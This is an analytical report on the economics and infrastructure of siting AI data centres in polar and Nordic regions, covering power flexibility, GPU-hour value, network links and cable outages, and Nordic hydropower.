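Emerald AI, which makes software for adjusting data centres' power use, has tested how well AI clusters can respond to a shortage on the grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first field trial, at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. The software could lower the GPUs' power limit, move a job onto fewer GPUs or pause it. Each job's label gave the largest slowdown its owner would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The cluster met its power targets in all 33 experiments without slowing any job beyond its limit.

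*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* reports later trials in London and the United States. Over five days, the London cluster received 22 requests from the grid companies, some without warning. In the American trial, the operators limited the power of a cluster in Virginia, and software sent about 10% of its live traffic to an identical cluster in Chicago. Users of the Virginia cluster waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin.

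| Trial | Computers | Power cut or limit | Time to reach it | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 (two events) | 256 A100 GPUs | 25% | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| London, emergency test | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW | About 30% | 40 seconds | – |
| London, longer tests | Same cluster | 10–40% | – | 2–10 hours |
| Virginia | 80 H100 GPUs, 60 kW | Limit of 375 watts per GPU | 15 minutes | 3 hours |

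Emerald AI's staff and their partners wrote up these trials, but the utilities set the targets in Phoenix and sent the requests in London. The results are good evidence that a cluster can run on a quarter less power for an afternoon without disturbing urgent work. They provide little evidence about a polar site, because no trial switched off a whole cluster or lasted longer than ten hours.

The trials dealt with much smaller losses of computing time than a polar site would face. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Each data centre would then lose the equivalent of up to 50 hours at full power. A polar site that shut down for 120 dark days would lose 2,880 hours, nearly 58 times as much. The researchers also treated the time spent on checkpoints as negligible,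 because grid emergencies are rare and training jobs run for days or weeks. That assumption would not hold for a site that stopped whenever the wind dropped.

Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible data centres. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) describes how a data centre can draw less from the grid by shifting its work, or by using batteries or its own generators, which let the chips keep running.

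### The value of a GPU-hour

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put a price on the computing that an owner loses for lack of power. They modelled data centres full of H100s at 4,317 locations in the continental United States, excluding Alaska. At each, they compared a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One converts its output to alternating current (AC), which is what the grid supplies. The other sends direct current (DC) to the computers, which avoids some equipment and energy losses. Each off-grid system had to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours in a year.

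The study values a GPU-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. An owner whose own work is worth less than that could rent the chip to someone else, so the researchers treat the figure as a floor. They then add the value of the computing lost during construction to the usual cost of energy:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + value of GPU-hours lost while waiting) ÷ energy delivered

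The model discounts both the costs and the energy at 7% a year.

Grid power is generally the cheapest if you ignore the wait for power. DC solar costs an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour less than AC solar, a saving of 18%. At a site for 100,000 GPUs in West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents and AC solar 33 cents. The researchers assume that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four because of the queue for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. When they include the cost of computing lost during the wait, DC solar is the cheapest choice at 85% of the locations. If gas plants took only three years, that share would fall to 56%.

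Waiting three extra years would cost $63,000 per GPU at $2.40 an hour, more than the $40,000 assumed earlier for a GPU with its share of the servers and network. This probably overstates the cost of delay, because few companies would buy chips three years before they had power for them. A company that delays its purchase loses the profit it would have made, but it keeps its money and can buy a newer chip later. Even so, starting earlier seems to matter more than cheap power. A year of computing is worth $21,000 per GPU, while power that costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour adds only about $1,150 a year. A remote site with expensive power could therefore be the better choice if it were ready first.

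The objection about delayed purchases does not help the owner of a seasonal site, because the chips are already in the building and age even when idle.

Newkirk and colleagues use the same method to value reliability, and estimate that raising uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nine more hours of computing in every hundred are worth 21.6 cents per hour when averaged over all hundred hours, and an H100 with its share of cooling uses about one kilowatt-hour each hour. The extra panels and batteries cost less than this in every US climate zone except the one represented by Seattle. Raising uptime further to 99.9% is worth only about 2 cents, and the researchers found no location where the value of computing alone covered the cost. By the same arithmetic, keeping a polar site running through 120 dark days would be worth about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour.

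The study also shows how much a site's darkest five days can add to the cost of solar power. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California both average about 5 kWh of sunlight per square metre per day over the year. Solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site but 61 cents at the California one, where the worst five days are much darker.

The model leaves out wind, which supplies most of the winter energy in the best polar designs. Its solar costs are also slightly low because it uses a typical year's weather. When the researchers repeated the calculation with actual weather from 2010 to 2023, the typical-year cost was a median 4.5% below the average.

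### When to burn costly fuel

In the study, a site for 100,000 GPUs has a design load of about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW per GPU with cooling and other overhead. At that load, electricity for one GPU-hour costs 13 cents if the price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 66 cents if the price is 50 cents. The computing is worth $2.40 per GPU-hour, so $1.74 remains even at the higher price. Average power use is below the design load, so these figures slightly overstate the cost of electricity.

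An owner who already has the chips should keep them running as long as power costs less than $1.83 per kilowatt-hour ($2.40 ÷ 1.31). A village generator gets about 14 kWh from a gallon of diesel, so this limit is equivalent to a fuel price of about $25 a gallon. The table applies this test to the power costs from earlier sections.

| Power source | Cost per kWh | Power for one GPU-hour | Left over from $2.40 |
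|---|---|---|---|
| Large US factory's price | $0.07 | $0.09 | $2.31 |
| Diesel fuel, Galena | $0.36 | $0.47 | $1.93 |
| Village power, Koyuk (large user) | $0.57 | $0.74 | $1.66 |
| Cheapest mix, South Pole | $0.84 | $1.10 | $1.30 |
| Diesel fuel, Ambler | $1.45 | $1.90 | $0.50 |
| Diesel fuel, South Pole | $4.09 | $5.36 | −$2.96 |

The South Pole is the only site in the table where diesel costs more than the computing it would power is worth. At every other site, the owner loses less by burning the fuel than by stopping. That justifies running chips that are already there, but it is a poor reason to send them, because a company that has yet to choose a site would earn more from the same GPU wherever power costs 7 cents.

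Rental prices have risen above the study's figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82. Part of the difference is inflation, since Newkirk and colleagues use 2022 dollars. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, the most an owner should pay for power rises to $2.09 per kilowatt-hour.

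The price could easily fall again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. Rental prices are also an imperfect guide to what computing is worth. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that they moved in the opposite direction from the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to price their models' output. But even if the rental price of an H100 fell as far as $1.20, its owner should still run it on power that cost up to 92 cents.

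Long contracts pay less than short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculates that data centres earn about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7–18.7 million on five-year contracts. With year-round use, that is about $4.57 per kilowatt-hour for the short contracts and $1.11–2.13 for the long ones. Newkirk and colleagues' figure of $1.83 is within the long-contract range. At $1.11, it would no longer be worth burning diesel at Ambler.

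### Minutes, nights and months

Operators rarely need to stop jobs during a power shortage of a few minutes, because they can lower the GPUs' power limit instead. This takes almost no time and slows many jobs only slightly, though deeper cuts slow them more. Colangelo and colleagues found that pre-training jobs were more sensitive to moderate limits than fine-tuning or inference.

A nightly shutdown is technically simple, but a battery is much cheaper. Twelve idle hours cost about $29 of computing per GPU. Storing the 16 kWh the GPU would use in that time adds less than 50 cents, at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a battery that cycles every day. The solar panels that charge it cost more, but Newkirk and colleagues include them in their 27 cents for West Texas. A solar site in the desert therefore has little reason to stop at night.

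Storing enough summer sunlight in batteries to last a whole winter would cost more than stopping, because a battery that cycles once a year adds about $10 per kilowatt-hour, far above the $1.83 limit. Burning diesel at Galena's price would cost less than stopping. For the 100 MW site in the previous section, 120 days of fuel would cost about $100 million, while stopping would forfeit about $500 million of computing. The owner would also need tanks for 21 million gallons and enough generators for the whole load. At a typical $800 per kilowatt, the generators would cost about $80 million, less than a fifth of the value of one winter's lost computing. An owner might still refuse to burn diesel, because each GPU-hour would release about 1 kg of carbon dioxide.

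With checkpoints, an operator could save a training run in November and resume it in March, but a company that wants a competitive model would not wait four months for it. More likely, the operator would schedule jobs to finish before the dark and leave the machines idle until spring. The chips would still lose value. H100 contract prices fell from $2.65–3.30 an hour in late 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. They recovered to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026, so chips can occasionally rent for more after a winter's wait, but no owner could have counted on that.

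### A site that runs only in summer

If each $40,000 GPU lasts five years, it costs $8,000 a year however much it runs, so running it for fewer hours raises the cost per hour. The table gives the cost of chips and power per GPU-hour, excluding the building, staff, network and interest.

| Operating pattern | Hours a year | Chips | Power | Total per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All year at the US factory price | 8,672 | $0.92 | $0.09 | $1.01 |
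| All year at Kotzebue's 52 cents | 8,672 | $0.92 | $0.68 | $1.60 |
| Off for 120 dark days, free power | 5,880 | $1.36 | $0 | $1.36 |
| April to August, free power | 3,672 | $2.18 | $0 | $2.18 |
| April to August, Arctic solar at 31 cents | 3,672 | $2.18 | $0.41 | $2.59 |

Even with free electricity, a site that runs from April to August costs more than twice as much per GPU-hour as a year-round site paying the factory price for power. The two would cost the same only if the year-round site paid 96 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the seasonal site stopped for just the 120 darkest days, that break-even price would fall to 33 cents, but the site would need a power source other than the sun in early spring and late autumn.

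Summer power would also cost money. The last row uses 31 cents, the previous section's lower estimate for a solar farm in Kotzebue, which assumes a buyer for all the output. At that price, chips and power alone would cost more than the $2.40 rent the study assumes, and nearly as much as the October price of $2.74.

The contract figures also show that a site running only from April to August would not recover its building cost, even at the highest contract rate. Cape Fear Advisors puts that cost, spread over five years, at $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt a year. A five-year contract that paid $9.7–18.7 million for full-time use would bring in only $4.1–7.8 million for April to August at the same hourly rate.

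### A pair of sites in opposite hemispheres

The Arctic and Antarctic have summer at opposite times of year, so a company could build a site in each and send its work to whichever has sunlight. Moving the work would be easy. With six months of power at each site, the 10% rule would allow 18 days for each move, and a link of about 50 megabits per second could transfer a 10-terabyte checkpoint in that time.

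The chips are the expensive part, and the company would have to buy two full sets and leave one idle at any time. If each set ran for half the year, the chips would cost $1.83 per GPU-hour, which equals the total cost per GPU-hour of a single year-round site that paid 69 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The DC solar and battery system in West Texas would deliver power all year for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour.

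Expecting each site to run for half the year is also optimistic, because strong sunlight lasts only about five months in Longyearbyen and at the South Pole. In March and September, both sites would be short of power.

Moving one set of chips between the hemispheres would avoid buying a second set, but the computers would be out of use while staff packed, shipped, reinstalled and tested them. If each move took four weeks, two moves a year would lose $3,200 of computing per GPU, equivalent to paying 28 cents more per kilowatt-hour all year, before freight and breakages.

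### Older chips

Stopping is easier to justify when chips are cheap. With free power, an April-to-August site would match a year-round site that pays the factory price for power if each GPU cost less than about $560 a year, compared with $8,000 a year for a new one. A chip that a company has already written off in its accounts doesn't necessarily meet this test, because if someone would buy or rent it, the owner gives up that income by leaving it idle.

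Estimates of what old chips can earn vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices for November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, and $1.06 for older ones. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the cheapest offers it finds, including an A100 (released in 2020) at 13 cents an hour and a V100 (2017) at 5.3 cents. These offers are not typical, since its cheapest H100 is 15.8 cents, a small fraction of the price in recorded transactions. The advertised medians may be too high, because some of the chips on offer probably have no customers.

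When a chip earns very little, the cost of electricity decides whether it should run. If overhead grows in proportion to a chip's power rating, an A100 draws about 0.75 kW and a V100 about 0.56 kW. An A100 that earns 13 cents an hour is then worth running only if power costs less than about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a V100 that earns 5.3 cents an hour, the limit is about 9 cents. Most Alaskan power is too expensive for either. If the V100 really earned $1.06 an hour, its owner could pay up to $1.89 per kilowatt-hour and should run it all winter on diesel.

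Old chips therefore suit seasonal power only once their rental price has fallen close to their running cost. Such chips could become plentiful where power is scarce, because an operator with a fixed supply earns more by using it for new GPUs. But their income would not cover the cost of a new Arctic site. An A100 rented at 13 cents an hour would earn about $480 between April and August. A conventional data centre building costs roughly $10,000 per kilowatt without computers, so this chip's share would be $7,500, or more than 15 summers' income. Solar power at Kotzebue's price of 31 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 23 cents per GPU-hour, so the chip would lose money even if the building were free.

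The most plausible use is a few racks of old GPUs in an existing building beside a hydroelectric plant that has more water in summer than it needs to supply its customers. The power would cost almost nothing extra, and the owner could switch the machines off in winter without losing much income. Old chips do less computing per kilowatt-hour than new ones, but this matters little when the water would otherwise bypass the turbines.

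## How much network capacity does batch computing need?

Most batch computing needs only a small part of one subsea cable's capacity. By a rough estimate, a 100 MW site that processed text around the clock would need about 12 gigabits per second, and the three cables between Iceland and Europe could carry 17,000 times as much. Losing its link altogether is a bigger danger for a remote site than running short of capacity. Sea ice cut the same Alaskan cable in 2023 and 2025, and both times the repair ship had to wait for the ice to clear.

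### Delay, bandwidth and reliability

Delay is how long a message takes to arrive, bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and reliability is how much of the time the link works. A link can be good on one measure and poor on another. For example, a plane loaded with hard disks has a delay of hours or days, but more bandwidth than many cables.

A signal takes only about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre, a delay that makes no difference to a queued job. Delay matters far more between the GPUs of a training cluster.

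Text needs little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes of English text, so a GPU that reads and writes an assumed 5,000 tokens a second transfers 20 kilobytes (160 kilobits) per second. At that rate, the 72,000 H100s of a 100 MW site would need 11.5 Gbit/s, and Greensparc's 256-GPU unit would need 41 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A small model could process tokens several times faster, which would raise these figures proportionally. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

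The length of the longest outage matters more than average reliability. A link that works 98% of the time could fail for half an hour every day or for a whole week each winter. A batch inference service could cope with the daily half hour, but a week's outage would far exceed the 24-hour limit at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a training run can continue without a link once its data is on local disks, although engineers elsewhere can't watch it or fix it.

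| Work | Effect of delay | Bandwidth | Longest tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at one site | None | High while the data arrives, then low | Weeks, with skilled staff on site |
| Synthetic data generation | None | Low | Weeks, because the output can wait on disk |
| Evaluation | None | Low once the model has arrived | Days |
| Batch inference | Small | Low for text, high for video | Under 24 hours |
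| Agents using live websites | Adds up over many requests | Moderate to high | Minutes |
| One training run at several sites | Depends on the method | Moderate to very high | Minutes to hours |

### How long a transfer takes

The time to send a file, in seconds, is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the link's speed in bits per second. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A 10 Gbit/s link can carry it in 800 seconds.

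The table also includes a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used to train Llama 3, and a million hours of video compressed to 5 Mbit/s.

| Data | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's largest batch | 256 MB | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
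| Large training checkpoint | 10 TB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Text corpus | 60 TB | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| Million hours of video | 2,250 TB | 5.7 years | 208 days | 21 days | 50 hours |

These times are for a transfer that has the whole link to itself and runs at full speed, so real transfers take longer. But ordinary compression shrinks text to perhaps a third of its size.

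Training can start before all the data has arrived, which makes the 56-day transfer less of a problem. A run that reads 60 TB over three months needs an average of 62 Mbit/s. The operator would have to shuffle the data before sending it and keep some in reserve at the site for outages. Such a link could not carry hourly checkpoints of 10 TB, but these can stay on local disks, and only the finished model has to be sent.

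Shipping hard drives is often faster than sending data over a low-capacity link. The text corpus fits on two 30 TB drives, and if they take a week to arrive, the average speed is about 800 Mbit/s. The million hours of video would fill 75 drives and average 30 Gbit/s over the same week. Copying adds time at both ends. A drive that writes 250 megabytes a second takes 33 hours to fill, but the operator can fill many at once.

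### Video, agents and split training runs

Video is the clearest case of batch work that needs a fast link, though the customer can sometimes reduce the amount of data before sending it. For example, a transcription job needs only the soundtrack, which at 64 kilobits per second is about 80 times smaller than the video above.

Agents need a link that works all the time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. If 10,000 agents train at once and each fetches a 1-megabyte web page every ten seconds, they need 8 Gbit/s. An extra 0.1 seconds of network delay per request would also slow an agent by up to 5%, because an agent takes about two seconds to write 200 words at the speed Epoch AI gives.

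An operator can avoid most of this by keeping the tools at the site. A programming agent needs only a local computer to run its code, and a research agent can practise on a stored copy of the web. A customer who wants today's prices or news still needs the live web.

Reinforcement learning can also run at two sites, with GPUs at the first attempting tasks and GPUs at the second updating the model. The first site then needs the new weights regularly. For a 1 TB model, an update every ten minutes takes 13 Gbit/s, an hourly one takes 2.2 Gbit/s, and a daily one takes 93 Mbit/s, nearly all of a 100 Mbit/s link. The written attempts sent back are usually much smaller than the weights.

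Splitting a single pre-training run across sites is harder. In the usual method, each site computes a correction to the weights at every step, and the sites then average their corrections. For the same model, each site would send about 1 TB per step, so a step every ten seconds would require about 800 Gbit/s in each direction.

Some methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before averaging. With 500 steps, the sites exchange data every 83 minutes, and the average data rate falls to 1.6 Gbit/s. But each exchange would still take 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link, so the GPUs would sit idle for part of every cycle unless they could keep training during the exchange. Infrequent averaging can also make the model learn less from the same amount of computing. A company with enough power at one site would have little reason to split the run.

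### The cables that exist

Iceland has far more network capacity than its data centres use. Farice's *Connecting Iceland to the world* lists the company's three cables to Europe, which entered service in 2004, 2009 and 2023. With upgraded equipment at the ends, they could carry 11, 40 and 145 terabits per second (Tbit/s). In 2023 they carried just over 3 Tbit/s, less than 2% of that capacity. Iceland also has a route to North America through Greenland. Farice plans a fourth cable, to Scotland, by 2030, with 16–24 pairs of fibres compared with six in the newest existing cable. Farice (2026) gives data centres as a main reason for the growth in demand.

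Narvik is on the Norwegian mainland, so its data can travel over land, and repair crews can reach a broken cable by road. Svalbard depends on two subsea cables from 2004. Their design life ends in 2028, when the state-owned company Space Norway plans to open a replacement, Arctic Way. Edvardsen (2026) reports in *To Upgrade Existing Subsea Fibre Cables to Svalbard* that the company will also upgrade the old cables to serve as a backup. In *Why are Arctic undersea cables going regional?*, Middleton and Rønning (2026) describe Arctic Way as mainly a defence project that has no purely commercial case and only limited spare capacity for other customers.

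Greenland already has a cable to Iceland and North America, and Denmark is paying for a new link to Europe from its defence budget. The EU has committed $119 million to a pan-Arctic cable with a direct link between Greenland and Europe (Udinmwen, 2026, *EU backs new Arctic subsea cable linking Greenland directly to Europe*). A developer in Greenland may have trouble arranging a satellite backup. Middleton and Rønning report that Tusass, the state-owned telecoms company, has effectively blocked Starlink to protect the income that pays for its own network.

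In northern Alaska, the main link is Quintillion's network. It runs under the sea for 1,200 miles from Nome to Prudhoe Bay, then over land for 500 miles to Fairbanks, where it joins cables to Anchorage, Seattle and Portland. Quintillion gives its capacity as 30 Tbit/s, expandable to 90 Tbit/s. Even a training run that needed 800 Gbit/s would use less than 3% of the 30 Tbit/s. Asmus and colleagues' biggest worry about Alaska was the lack of cables to overseas customers, but this matters much less for batch work than for live services.

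Prices for Arctic links are mostly private. Parker (2025), in *European Bandwidth Market*, puts the median price of 100 Gbit/s between Frankfurt and London at $1,150, presumably per month. If an Arctic link cost 100 times as much, the bill would be $1.4 million a year, about 2% of what a 100 MW site would spend on electricity at the price US factories pay. The network becomes a large expense only if the developer has to build a cable.

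### Satellites at high latitudes

Many communications satellites orbit above the equator and turn with the Earth, so they appear fixed in the sky. They are at most about 10° above the horizon at Utqiagvik and about 3° at Longyearbyen, and they are below the horizon at the poles. Low-orbit networks such as Starlink can cover these places because some of their satellites pass close to the poles.

An ordinary terminal for low-orbit satellites provides roughly 100 Mbit/s. That would be enough for the text traffic of Greensparc's unit, but a 100 MW site would need more than a hundred terminals, all sharing the same few satellites overhead. Satellite service is therefore a poor backup for a large data centre, though it is a good one for a village.

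### Broken cables

Farice's cables had no undersea faults between 2004 and 2023, though other northern cables have had them. The company credits a protection zone along its cables and its work with fishing fleets, whose gear is a common cause of damage.

| Cable | Break | Cause | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard (one of two) | January 2022 | Probably outside interference | 11 days until the backup returned |
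| Quintillion, off northern Alaska | June 2023 | Sea ice | 14 weeks |
| Quintillion, near the same place | January 2025 | Sea ice | Nearly 9 months |
| GCI, near Deering, Alaska | Reported in early 2026 | – | GCI planned to wait for summer |
| GCI, Aleutian Islands | May 2026 | – | About 3 weeks |

When one of Svalbard's two subsea cables broke, the other carried all the traffic and kept the service running. The cables lie about 5–10 km apart on the seabed, according to Space Norway's *Redundancy on primary telecom connection to Svalbard restored* (2022). That distance is enough to keep one accident from cutting both, but perhaps not to protect them from deliberate damage. The police investigated the break and dropped the case for lack of evidence.

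Ice damages cables in shallow water, where it can drag along the seabed. Ice cut Quintillion's cable on 11 June 2023, about 55 miles north of Oliktok Point, near Prudhoe Bay. The repair ship waited for days off Wainwright until the pack ice cleared from Point Barrow. According to Alaska Business' *Challenging Quintillion Cable Repair Complete* (2023), the water was too murky for the crew's underwater vehicle, so they dragged hooks along the seabed and caught one end of the cable. The other end was buried, and they couldn't find it until a sonar camera arrived by plane and supply boat. The work at the site took three weeks.

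The 2025 break took much longer to repair because it happened in midwinter. Within days, Quintillion's president warned that sea ice would keep ships out until late summer (Alaska Public Media, *Internet disruptions reported in Western Alaska due to apparent subsea cable break*, 2025). A cable ship has to hold its position while it finds both ends, lifts them to the surface and splices in a new length, and it can't do that in drifting ice. Quintillion estimated in its *Outage Update* that the repair would take up to a week once the ships arrived. The company did not restore all services until October (Casper, 2025).

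GCI, Alaska's largest communications company, faced the same wait at Deering, where it expected to restore service in summer, "after the ice goes out" (Broadband Breakfast, *GCI's Alaska Subsea Fiber Breaks Start to Pile Up and Cost Money*). When GCI's cable in the Aleutian Islands, which are farther south, failed in May 2026, a satellite backup restored phone service the same morning (KUCB, *GCI investigating possible subsea fiber damage*, 2026). Bad weather delayed the repair by only a few days, and crews finished it by mid-June (Stuart-Rasi, *Crews finish GCI fiber repair, restoring full service in the Aleutians*, 2026).

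If its network link failed, a 100 MW site that sold only batch inference would lose about $4.1 million a day, with 72,000 GPUs idle at $2.40 per GPU-hour. A fourteen-week outage would cost $400 million and a nine-month outage $1.1 billion. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the operator could switch some GPUs to training or synthetic data. For comparison, GCI bought all of Quintillion for $310 million in November 2026 (Krishnan, 2026, *GCI Completes Acquisition of Quintillion*). At these prices, a second route is worth far more to a large site than extra bandwidth on the first.

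A data centre near Deadhorse would probably have stayed online both times ice broke Quintillion's subsea cable. Both breaks were west of Prudhoe Bay, and the line from there to Fairbanks runs overland. But a site that relied on that line alone would have no backup if the line failed.

After the 2025 break, Quintillion buried the repaired section deeper and weighed parts of it down with bags of rock. It also plans a land cable from Utqiagvik to the oil fields. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Regional Manager's Decision* recommends allowing the 45-mile stretch on state land, where work is due to start in the winter of 2026–27. Crews would lay most of it directly on the frozen tundra. Another planned cable would run south from Nome and complete a ring around the state, so data could go the other way if one section broke. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, licensed new landing points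 for it in April 2026, according to its *Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026).

### Planned cables across the Arctic

Two projects would connect Europe and Asia through the Arctic, but in January 2026 Middleton and Rønning called both "far from being realised". Far North Fiber would pass through the Canadian Arctic and has a target date of 2029. Polar Connect would run near the North Pole and has a target date of 2031 (Middleton and Rønning, 2026). Together they are estimated to cost €4.3 billion. Finland's Arctic Connect, an earlier attempt, is suspended.

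Polar Connect would shorten the cable route between Europe and Japan to about 10,000 km, half the length of the shorter routes now in use. Bos (2026), in *Polar Connect*, lists €27 million in funding so far from the EU, Sweden and Nordic research networks, which is less than 1% of the estimated cost of the two cables. He notes that the central Arctic Ocean is up to 4,000 metres deep and has no icebergs that could damage the cable. But the ice on the surface is 2–6 metres thick, so laying and repairing the cable would require icebreakers.

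The ships may delay the project more than the cable. *Feasibility study on Arctic Route options* proposes converting a Finnish icebreaker to lay the cable while Sweden's Oden and a new heavy Swedish icebreaker clear the way. The new ship would be delivered three to four years after it was ordered. According to *EU boosts funding for Polar Connect to accelerate Arctic subsea cable development*, in late 2025 Sweden had not committed the money, and survey ships had mapped 45% of the route. In November 2026, Telecompaper's *NordUnet extends partnership with Kreonet to cover Polar Connect* still called the cable "proposed". A 2031 opening looks optimistic, and a data centre developer would be unwise to rely on it.

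### A data centre at the South Pole

IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, has run a small data centre on a low-bandwidth link since 2007. Its thousands of sensors are more than a kilometre down in the ice. *Operating a Data Center at the South Pole*, a set of IceCube slides from about 2009, describes 130 servers in a former dormitory. They drew about 50 kW of the station's 900 kW. Fans cooled them with outside air, but the slides still list cooling as a problem, along with unsteady power and static electricity in the dry air. Staff had to plan spare parts and upgrades before the station closed for the winter, and they tested changes on a copy of the system in Wisconsin.

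The detector later produced about 1 TB of data a day, according to an article from around 2022 by the trade publication DCD. Computers at the Pole did limited processing, and the team sent about 100 GB a day by satellite, an average of 9 Mbit/s. The rest, roughly 330 TB, left by plane once a year on hard drives. The drives carried nine times as much data as the satellites, but with a delay of up to a year. Nathan Whitehorn, a physicist at Michigan State University, told DCD that researchers had to hope the data was good, because a fault could go unnoticed until the drives arrived.

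The Pole then depended on three old satellites, each in view for 3.5 to 6 hours a day. One of them had a 300 Mbit/s channel for research data, which could carry IceCube's daily 100 GB in about 45 minutes. Files still typically took a day or two to arrive because many steps along the way could fail. The US National Science Foundation has considered a subsea cable from New Zealand to McMurdo, but extending it to the Pole would mean crossing a mountain range and ice that moves at different speeds.

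Some AI work would fit within these limits. IceCube's 50 kW would run about 36 H100s, which at 5,000 tokens a second each would read and write 62 GB of text a day. That is less than the 100 GB allowance, so power would limit the site before bandwidth did. But a delay of a day or two would miss the 24-hour deadline of today's batch services. Generating synthetic data would suit the Pole better, because it has no deadline and 36 GPUs writing 1,000 tokens a second each would produce only 12 GB a day.

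New models would mostly have to arrive on disk. Sending 1 TB of weights by satellite would use ten days' data allowance, and sending a 60 TB text corpus would take 600 days. Disks holding the corpus would fit in a visitor's hand luggage. Staff could load a model and its data in summer and run jobs through the winter, but they could run agents that browse the web for only a few hours a day.

The most useful AI job at the Pole would be sorting IceCube's data. A model there could search each day's terabyte for unusual events and send those first, so physicists wouldn't have to wait a year for them. Unlike synthetic data or customers' requests, this data is collected at the Pole, and the satellite link doesn't have the capacity to send all of it somewhere cheaper for processing.

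## Why did data centres go to the Nordic north, and what limits them now?

Operators went to the Nordic north mainly for hydropower, which was cheap there because it had few other buyers. The cold was an added benefit. In northern Norway, industrial customers have now reserved enough grid capacity to use twice the region's surplus power. In April 2026 the grid company stopped taking new reservations from large users in much of the region.

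### From Facebook to Nscale

Facebook opened its first data centre outside the United States in 2013, in Luleå, a port in Sweden's northernmost county. According to The New Republic, local politicians and business people had renamed the area the Node Pole and were promoting its cheap hydropower and natural cooling to other companies. Facebook said the local power supply was reliable enough for it to install 70% fewer backup generators.

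Verne Global opened a data centre on a former NATO base in Iceland in 2012, and the carmaker BMW soon moved its crash simulations to the site, a typical batch job.

Cryptocurrency miners came next. Their computers repeat a calculation for a chance to earn new coins, which takes a lot of electricity and hardly any network capacity. In 2017 the company Kolos announced plans to build the world's largest data centre at Ballangen, near Narvik. Slashdot's *'Biggest Data Center' To Be Built in Arctic*, a summary of a BBC report, lists chilled air and abundant hydropower as the site's selling points. A cryptocurrency company bought Kolos in 2018, but nobody built the data centre.

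Nscale, the company now building at Narvik, also grew out of cryptocurrency mining. Its founder, Josh Payne, previously ran Arkon Energy, which mined with stranded energy, as Perrigo recounts in *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (2026). Arkon lost $102 million in 2024 on revenue of $19 million. Payne wound it down and started Nscale to build AI data centres, which, like mining, need cheap power and buildings full of chips.

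In July 2025 Nscale, OpenAI and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a site for 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in northern Norway (Aker, 2025). Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026) reports a forecast that data centres in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark will use 28 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 8 TWh in 2024. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours.

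### Cheap power or cool air?

Promoters usually mention hydropower and cold air together, so their statements don't show which mattered more. In w.media's *Just chill*, for example, one Nordic operator cites both the cool climate and direct access to 1.1 gigawatts of hydropower as reasons for its location.

Electricity prices are a better guide. Perrigo reports that Nscale secured electricity in Norway at 3 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a European average of 10 cents. A 230 MW site, the size of the first phase at Narvik, uses about 2 TWh a year if it runs all the time. Paying 3.5 cents instead of 10 would save it about $130 million a year. Even a hot site that needs chillers for much of the year would use only about 11% more electricity, which would cost $22 million at the European price. Cheap power therefore saves about six times as much as cold weather. The cold probably mattered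 more to Facebook in 2013, when servers were air-cooled.

Nscale's choices elsewhere also suggest that power is the main consideration. It is building a much larger data centre in West Virginia, beside a gas plant with no connection to the grid. Daniel Shapiro, its chief power and energy officer, told Perrigo that in North America only natural gas meets the "scale, speed, and reliability demands of AI infrastructure". Other big Norwegian sites are in the south, where summers are warmer. *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*, from AlgorithmWatch, describes a 90 MW site near Oslo for TikTok and a Google site of up to 240 MW farther south.

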